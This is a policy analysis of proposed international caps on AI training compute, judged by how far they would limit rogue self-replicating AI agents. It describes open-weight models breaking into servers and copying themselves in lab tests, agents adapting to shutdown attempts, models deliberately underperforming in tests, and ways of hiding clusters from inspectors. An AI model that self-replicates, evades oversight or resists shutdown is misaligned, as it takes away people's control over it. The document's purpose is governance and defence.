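*How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposals in July 2026. Four specify a ceiling, and the other four describe ways to check compliance without specifying one.

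| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Requires approval, a licence or monitoring above | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None, but inspectors monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and others) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given | Not given |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP a second |
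| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP a second |

Limits on training speed can matter more than limits on total compute. *A Narrow Path* proposes a speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, roughly the top speed of 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a run would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Few developers would wait that long, so the speed limit would usually stop them well before the limit on total compute did. Aguirre's higher speed limit would let a run reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

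According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore far below what leading developers already use, while a cap of 10²⁷ would let them use more than they do now. Aguirre, who warned that nobody could unplug an escaped agent, is among those proposing the higher cap.

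### Why MIRI chose 10²⁴

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them. But developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Compute is a rough guide to ability, but developers can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips.

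Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues for braking early. It had two further reasons for a low ceiling:

- Leading models already seemed close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research.
- MIRI expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect, and better methods would make a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable by then.

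MIRI set the ceiling slightly below the compute used to train some models that were already near the frontier. Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI admits that even this ceiling is a gamble.

The draft agreement also sets rules for smaller runs. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must give inspectors the training code and access to the data, and may use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and the agreement's technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do that much computing, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident.

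The draft's other limit bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training here means any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that governments can't stop people from using the ones with public weights, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. Small modifications would still be legal, and the limit allows a lot of further training for a small model. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, could be trained on roughly 600 billion more tokens with 10²³ FLOP.

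People could also keep running every existing model, including those above the ceiling. MIRI allows this because it doesn't think today's models are dangerous in the way superintelligence would be. The exemption makes less sense if the concern is rogue agents, because it covers all the open-weight models that have already copied themselves in laboratories.

### Why the cap applies to training

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. To control the use of a dangerous model, inspectors would therefore have to watch every server room that could hold a copy.

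Governments also couldn't correct a mistake by ordering the developer to delete the model. Developers normally train a leading model on many chips, which creates many copies of the weights, and they save more copies during training. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary disk. A developer that deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

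Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, published this analysis in August 2026. He lists 15 developments that could cost governments their ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers the political influence of AI companies reversible, for example, and the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse:

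- continued algorithmic progress;
- new ways of building AI, or of getting more from a model by running it for longer;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of autonomous models that can get computing power, copy themselves and adapt to attempts to shut them down.

The last of these is another term for a rogue population. Barnett's rating is a judgement based on earlier work, including Vermeer's study of emergency measures, so it adds no new evidence about how well defenders would do. He also qualifies the claim, writing that some models capable of ARA might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

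If the rogue agents were weak, governments could still restrain AI by finding large data centres and banning large training runs in them. Restraint would be much harder if the agents were good enough at AI research to produce better models, or could do catastrophic damage directly. Governments would then have to monitor even small clusters and also find the agents themselves.

This is a good argument for acting before such a model exists, but it is harder to say when that will be. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm, if it could substantially help to develop a model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. He says existing systems don't qualify, but it is hard to rule out that somebody could modify one of today's best open-weight models into a useful AI researcher. Barnett also acknowledges that governments may recognise a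 point of no return only after they have passed it.

### Whether the ceilings would catch models that already replicate

The models that have copied themselves in laboratories provide a test of the proposed ceilings. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, but there is a standard way to estimate it, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper about training data, applies to a range of open models:

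training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The factor of six arises because, for each training token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights.

Alibaba Cloud describes Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's four-country chain, as "dense", which means that it uses all 27 billion weights for every token. The number of training tokens is an assumption. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages for an earlier generation: over 30 trillion tokens, then about 5 trillion, then hundreds of billions. That comes to about 36 trillion. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, use the same figure for Qwen3.5 and warn that the true one may be larger. If it also holds for Qwen3.6-27B, the model took

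6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Some of the other replicating models are "mixtures of experts", which divide many of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token. The estimate counts only the weights in use. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, is the same size. *LLM Tech Report Notes* (2025) gives 18 trillion training tokens for the older Qwen2.5 models.

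| Model that copied itself | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Ceilings it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP | None |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 18 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 10 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ |
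| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ |

The two Qwen2.5 models already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, so their task was easier than that of the other three models, which had to break in first. The 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model succeeded in 30 percent of its trials, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the paper on the Fudan group's larger test.

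The ceilings of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ would have allowed every model in the table. They would probably also have allowed the larger models in Fudan's first tests, which had about 70 billion weights each. Epoch AI estimates that one model of that size, Meta's Llama-3 70B, took just under 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A cap meant to keep replicating models from being built at all would have to use the lowest ceiling.

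Even a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B, whose estimated training compute is about a third lower. Air and colleagues found that it broke into a machine and installed a working copy of itself in 4 of 31 runs. The compute estimate could be wrong, and the model would exceed the ceiling if Alibaba trained it on more than about 56 trillion tokens or used a lot of compute in later stages that the estimate leaves out. The finding that Qwen3.6-27B exceeds the ceiling is more secure, since that model would fall below it only if Alibaba had used fewer than about 6 trillion tokens.

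A run like the one for Qwen3.6-35B would still need the inspectors' approval under MIRI's draft, and their decision would depend on what they looked for. The draft lets the technical body test new models in secret and change the thresholds, so that body could test for replication. But if the first sign of danger was a finished model that could copy itself, the weights would already exist, which is what a compute cap is supposed to prevent.

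A low ceiling would also push developers towards designs that need less compute, such as mixtures of experts or small models trained on a lot of text. *UberWeb* estimates that training Qwen3-4B took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the lowest ceiling, and that Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴, just over it.

#### How much ability fits under the monitoring line

Limite 1B, a mathematics model released in November 2026, took far less compute than any of these. It has about a billion weights and used an estimated 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a fifth of the amount at which monitoring starts under MIRI's draft. It still scored 94 percent on the 2026 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Prignano and colleagues trained the base model on 48 H100s. The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 outside a monitored facility, and 16 running at half their peak speed could do the same amount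 of computing in two and a half days.

Limite is a poor guide to replication because it is so narrow that it sometimes turns non-mathematical requests into mathematical problems. An agent that breaks into a server has to read unfamiliar error messages, follow documentation and recover from mistakes, which probably takes broader training.

Limite's training method may matter more than its score. Much of its training text was synthetic, and the team then trained it on millions of filtered solutions. The draft agreement would let people keep running existing models, so developers could use those models to write training material for small new ones. Nobody seems to have shown that this would produce a model that is good at replicating itself with so little compute, but a limit on FLOP alone wouldn't prevent someone from trying.

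### How algorithmic progress lowers the barrier

Estimates of how fast algorithmic progress weakens a fixed ceiling vary enormously. Barnett cites a range from 3 to 60 times a year. If the compute needed for some ability is now C, and falls by a factor of a each year, the ability fits under a ceiling L after

t = ln(C/L) / ln(a) years

The table applies this to Qwen3.6-27B and to a hypothetical model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The last column matters because nobody would need permission for a training run below 10²² FLOP.

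| Compute needed today | Yearly improvement | Time until it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until it fits under 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Qwen3.6-27B) | 3 times | 1.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Qwen3.6-27B) | 60 times | 5 months | 19 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Training an equivalent of Qwen3.6-27B in 2028 would make little difference, since anyone can already download the original. The rows for the larger model matter more because they show how long the lowest ceiling could keep developers from building something well beyond today's replicating models. The delay would be about four years at the slow rate and little more than one year at the fast rate.

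The fast rate is the top of the range, and it might not last under a cap, because developers often test new methods in large experiments, which a cap would make illegal. The estimates also describe general ability, and the ability to replicate could improve faster or slower. But even the slow rate is only an average, and a single invention can bring much more progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress.

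Better scaffolding and post-training would add to this, because they can make an existing model better at replicating itself while using little or none of the compute that a cap counts.

#### Restricting research as well

Because of this kind of progress, MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, more efficient AI chips, and training across scattered computers. The technical body could monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

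Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think a cap would fail without them. If research keeps making training three times more efficient each year, they argue, ordinary home computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. They say it is unclear whether governments could monitor everyone's computer, and they think doing so would be wrong anyway. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

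Enforcing those limits on research would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Researchers could still move to a country that refused to take part, and a government might run a secret programme.

AI that can do research is a bigger problem for this plan, because inspectors can keep track of a few thousand specialists but can't interview every copy of a model. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate the work. Rogue agents that could do research would be outside the rules altogether, although they would still need somewhere to test their ideas.

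### The lowest ceiling is the hardest to enforce

Enforcing a cap low enough to cover today's replicating models also means detecting much smaller training runs. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each ceiling if their H100s ran at half speed. The last column summarises what *How to Catch a GPU* concludes about finding a cluster of that size.

| Size of cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | How visible it is |
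|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years | Has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years | Satellites can usually find it unless somebody hides it |

A large data centre is recognisable by its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large water-cooled equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In a test, the program found all the facilities above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The 10,000-chip detection threshold rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities.

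Governments could enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP against anyone without an enormous data centre, but that cap would allow models far beyond the ones that already replicate. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder to enforce, because a developer with 1,000 hidden H100s could train a model comparable to Qwen3.6-27B in about four and a half months, in a building that looks ordinary from above.

There are certainly enough chips for this. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Governments could keep that number from growing by tracking new chips from the factory, since only a few companies make them, but they would have to find the older ones by other means.

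Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads a run over many separate clusters. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this on unmonitored clusters by limiting their memory and the speed of the connections between them. Barnett notes that both leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training.

Violations of a cap matter less if the goal is to limit rogue agents than if it is to prevent superintelligence. MIRI wants to prevent even one violation because it believes a single superintelligence could kill everyone. But a cap could make rogue agents less capable without perfect compliance. Their most likely source of better models is open-weight releases from well-known companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have offices, staff and customers. If those companies obeyed the cap, the regular supply of better models would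 stop, even if a few secret projects continued. A government that secretly trained a model would also have good reason not to release it.

### What rogue agents could still run

On the day it took effect, a cap would not affect rogue agents that already existed or the public models they could run. The largest cluster that could stay outside a monitored facility, 16 H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold the weights of the largest open models, which Barnett puts at about a terabyte, and far more than Qwen3.6-27B needs.

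Inspectors might not notice rogue copies in monitored data centres either, because their main job would be to tell training from inference, and a rogue copy does only inference. Inspectors could be told to look for other things too, but a cap on training wouldn't require it.

The benefit would come later, as developers stopped releasing models above the cap. Without a cap, rogue agents can switch to a better open-weight model every few months, and a single release might let them copy themselves faster than defenders can remove them. A cap would limit them to existing models, small modifications of those models, and new models trained below the limit. It would also make future closed models less capable than they would otherwise be, and therefore less dangerous if somebody stole them or they copied themselves out. Defenders would lose access to better models too, but they could use the time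 to patch their systems and learn how the existing agents behave.

How much this helps depends on how capable public models are when the cap begins. If governments took one or two years to agree on a cap, as MIRI originally assumed, open-weight models would probably catch up with today's best closed models in that time. They trail by only four to seven months in hacking ability. The cap would then hold rogue agents near the level of today's best closed models, which are far more capable than the small Qwen models that have copied themselves so far.

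## Whether the danger justifies a cap rather than narrower measures

Rogue agents alone would justify a training-compute cap if it averted more harm, weighted by probability, than it cost, and if cheaper measures wouldn't avert most of that harm anyway. The cap pays for itself when

p × s × H > C

where p is the chance that a rogue population becomes catastrophic, s is the share of that risk the cap removes, H is the harm a catastrophe would do, and C is the cost of the cap.

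Nobody has a good estimate of any of the four, so the numbers in the table are invented. The harm in the table is $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and the cost of the cap is $6 trillion. A cap would cost about that much if it slowed growth by 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years. A $110 trillion economy would then produce 0.1 percent less in the first year and 1 percent less in the tenth, and the losses would add up to 5.5 percent of a year's output.

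| Invented numbers | Chance of catastrophe | Share of risk the cap removes | Expected harm averted | Worth $6 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1% | 20% | $0.2 trillion | No |
| Worried | 20% | 60% | $12 trillion | Yes |
| Worried, but with a weak cap | 20% | 20% | $4 trillion | No |
| Worried, after narrower measures remove 70% of the risk | 6% | 60% | $3.6 trillion | No |

Some people would find a high estimate of the risk reasonable. Segerie and Gédéon put the chance of losing control at 60 percent if fully adaptive agents appear, so someone who thought such agents had a one-in-three chance of appearing would put the overall risk at 20 percent. That person could still reject the cap, which would not be justified if it removed only a fifth of the risk. The higher proposed ceilings might remove even less, since they would have allowed all the small models that have copied themselves.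 The cap would also be unjustified if narrower measures first removed more than half of the risk.

The result changes again if the catastrophe could be human extinction. At $10 million a life, slightly less than American regulators use, the deaths of eight billion people would count as a loss of $80,000 trillion. A cap that removed a fifth of the risk would pay for itself if rogue agents had about a 1 in 2,700 chance of causing extinction. The evidence on rogue agents is far too weak to distinguish that chance from one in a million, so the formula isn't much help here.

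### What a cap would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead in the technology, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

The lost benefits are probably the largest cost of a cap and the hardest to measure. People could keep using existing models, so the loss is whatever better ones would have done for medicine, science and ordinary work. Doubling the length of the cap would more than double this loss, because growth lost early on leaves the economy smaller in every later year. On the invented figures above, a ten-year cap would cost about $6 trillion and a 20-year cap about $23 trillion. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades.

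Verifying a cap would be intrusive. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips, because methods for checking them remotely aren't ready. Many of those chips sit in buildings that contain trade secrets, and some do government work. Countries couldn't rely on voluntary compliance, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

A government could also abuse the system, because AI hardware would be concentrated in known places and the government would have records of training runs and a list of important researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave control of it with between one and ten people. Someone who worries only about rogue agents can't use that reply, because their case for a cap doesn't include the risk of superintelligence,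 and so has nothing from it to weigh against the surveillance.

States that stay outside the agreement could undo much of its benefit. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese pact without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. They propose responding with export controls and sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting the offending project, which could add a risk of armed conflict. A member that quit could also resume large training runs quickly, since the agreement leaves its chips in place. They considered decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but chose the milder version to keep existing AI in use.

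A country that openly refused to join would help rogue agents more than one that cheated in secret, since its companies could publish models above the ceiling every few months. Its AI development might still slow somewhat. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil (to train their own models on) and less to steal. If so, even a purely American limit would somewhat slow the supply of better open-weight models.

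### What narrower measures could do instead

Six narrower measures each deal with part of the problem.

| Measure | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on releasing the weights of capable models | The supply of better models to rogue agents | Models that are already public, stolen models, and releases from countries without the limits |
| Security against theft | Thieves, leakers and models that try to copy themselves out | Agents that run open-weight models |
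| Customer checks at cloud companies | Many agents that rent chips | Hacked machines, stolen accounts and hosts that don't check |
| Hardening home devices | Fast-growing populations on television boxes and routers | Devices already in people's homes, and everything in data centres |
| Incident reporting | Nothing directly, but defenders would respond sooner | Agents that nobody notices |
| Defensive AI | Break-ins through flaws that defenders could find first | Organisations that don't use it, and agents that pay their rent |

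Limits on release are the closest substitute for a cap. Both cut off access to better models, and neither affects the ones people have already downloaded. But a release limit lets companies train whatever they like and sell access to it, so it gives up far fewer benefits. It is also much easier to check, because everybody can see a public release, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips may look like a hotel from above. However, other countries would discover a violation only when it was too late to reverse.

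A release limit would still need China's agreement, because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. It would also hurt businesses that run those models cheaply, researchers who study them, and countries with no leading AI company of their own. Anthropic stands to gain from less competition, but Willison quotes it as warning about cyberattacks and biological attacks while also saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

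Better security can't replace a release limit, but a release limit depends on it, because a private model is only as safe as the servers that store it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that inspectors already audit the cybersecurity of American nuclear power plants, and suggest that accredited private firms could do the same for AI developers. Such audits are among the few measures on the list that a government could require next year without settling any hard scientific question.

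Customer checks at cloud companies are a narrower measure than a cap, but most proposals for them aim to identify customers training very large models, so they ask providers to report heavy users of computing power. An agent that rents eight chips, or one, would use far too little computing power to be reported. Checks that caught rogue agents would also have to cover small customers, including students and start-ups, which would make them more of a nuisance than their supporters usually suggest.

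Incident reporting costs little, and it would be useful because some victims of the 2026 incidents hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. But incident counts are a poor measure of the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people. A population of rogue agents that avoided notice would add almost nothing to such a count.

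Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology would be enough. Some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Their best example is biological weapons. Even where defenders would win in the end, AI will probably be able to attack for a period before anyone has fixed the flaws. For computer networks, they accept that defenders might eventually secure all critical systems, so their objection is weaker for a danger that consists mainly of agents breaking into computers.

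If three of these measures each removed a third of the risk that the others left, together they would remove about 70 percent, which is enough to beat the cap in the table. The total would probably be lower, though, because agents can choose their route. Customer checks would push some of them towards hacked servers, and better-defended servers would push others back to careless hosts.

Most of the narrower measures, such as customer checks, hardened devices and defensive AI, have to keep working against each new generation of models, and one very capable open-weight release could defeat several of them at once. A cap would make such a release less likely, as would a release limit. This is an argument for a cap, but only against the risk that would remain under a release limit and good security, mainly from stolen models and countries that publish regardless. A country that refused to sign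 a release limit would probably refuse to sign a cap as well.

### Agreements that depend on a test

A government unsure about these numbers might prefer an agreement that tightens only if the danger appears. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement in which AI companies would stop work on a model that showed dangerous abilities in tests. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that leading laboratories should pause in that situation.

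Scholefield and colleagues turn the idea into a treaty. Countries would set a compute threshold, but crossing it would bring scrutiny instead of a ban:

- AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would examine each model above the threshold during training, with access to its inner workings.
- The developer would have to convince them that the risk of losing control, of other malfunctions and of misuse was acceptable.
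- If it couldn't, the country concerned would have to make it pause.
- Auditors would also check the developer's security and how it manages risk.

The United States and China would both have to join. Unlike some other proposals, this one would not exempt an international research laboratory.

This would cost much less than a cap as long as models kept passing, but it relies on tests that don't yet work very well. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt can change a model's score, that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance, and that testers can't certify a model as safe. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects ability tests as the main trigger. It proposes keeping a compute limit and using broad tests to decide when to lower it, for instance when a model matches an earlier score with less compute.

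Finke's paper is about when countries should relax a cap that is already in force. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed includes conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

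Members could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. This is short notice compared with other treaties, which would make a country's threat to leave more serious. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause.

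If training kept getting three times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the agreement's five-year term would produce a model that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. To keep containing the danger from rogue agents, the agreement would therefore have to lower its limit during the term, or restrict research, long before anyone considered raising the limit.

### Whether replication would make a good trigger

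Finke mentions a more direct approach, in which countries restrict AI systems that can self-replicate, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. But according to Finke, nobody has a definition of this ability that would still work when developers have strong reasons to evade it.

Replication has some advantages as a trigger. A tester can see whether a copy works, and Palisade's tests needed little more than rented machines. But if the trigger were any working copy on an easy target, open-weight models would have set it off by May 2026, when they were still far from supporting themselves.

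A stricter test would give a more convincing result. Scholefield and colleagues describe a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti to decide first what evidence would persuade a policymaker, then design a test that could provide it. For rogue agents, that evidence might be a copy that pays for its own servers for a month while a competent security team tries to find it. Few people would dispute that result, but the more convincing the test, the later the warning comes. By the time an agent passed this one, its model might have been public for months.

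The main weakness of a trigger for withholding model weights is that it can go off too late. Palisade tested the Qwen models after anyone could download them, when the weights could no longer be withheld. Abilities can also improve after release, as people build better scaffolding or train the model further. A model that fails a laboratory test in March, without deliberately underperforming, might pass in September even if the published file hasn't changed.

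The testing would have to be fairly thorough. If a model succeeds in copying itself in one attempt in 20 on average, there is about a one-in-five chance that 30 runs would produce no copies. Testers would need about 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one copy. They would also have to remove the model's refusals first, because a thief with the weights could do the same.

Replication tests would therefore work better as a condition for releasing weights than as a signal to stop training. If a public body tested each capable model while only its developer had the weights, they could still be kept private after a bad result. The body would leave a margin for later improvements, and it would have to show only that releasing the weights would be hard to reverse, not that the model could cause a catastrophe.

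### Who has asked for limits on replication

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This covers both exact copies and new systems that are at least as capable. The scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

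Taken literally, the line concerns what a system can do, so some open-weight models have already crossed it. Palisade's researchers approved the copying but didn't help once it began. However, the scientists didn't ask for a training-compute cap. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or ability, and developers to be responsible for showing that their systems wouldn't cross the lines.

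The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) was broader and vaguer. Its backers, with Segerie as one of the lead organisers, launched it at the United Nations that September, and the list of prominent signatories has since grown to more than 300. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Self-replication isn't in the call itself, but the questions and answers published with its French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, give a ban on systems capable of unauthorised replication as one example, while adding that the campaign endorses no specific line. With less than a month left, governments don't seem to be close to an agreement.

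In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that Clark described, employees of AI companies asked Washington to help build the means to slow AI development, not to set a particular limit. The statement, which had 1,386 signatories at a later count, doesn't mention replication. The signatories worry that AI systems doing AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

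The companies have moved closer to this view. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape the wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. In its endorsement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI places that need "at some point in the future". The signatories say that no company is in a position to slow down alone, which is plausible but also suits companies that don't want to slow down.

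The break-ins of 2026 have helped build support in Congress for pacing AI development. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a statement from the New Jersey congressman, cites OpenAI and Anthropic models that had "escaped their secure training environments". That is wrong about Anthropic's models, which had internet access because of a configuration error. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) calling on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

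The White House was less receptive. AI risk topped the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But by 25 September Trump was calling for leaving AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with Xi's. No government appears to have proposed a global training-compute cap since then.

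### What advocates of a cap are worried about

Supporters of a cap mostly want it because of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that humanity could probably survive cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might cause as a tool. They propose a halt mainly because they expect a misaligned superintelligence to take over permanently. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed a similar call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it's safe and the public strongly supports it.

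The statements that name replication include no call for a cap, and the main proposals for one don't depend on the risk of replication. Somebody who accepts the argument about superintelligence already has enough reason to support a cap, and can treat any reduction in rogue agents as an added benefit. But the size of that benefit depends on where the cap is set. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP may make sense for keeping AI below superintelligence, but it would let companies go on publishing better models for rogue agents to run.
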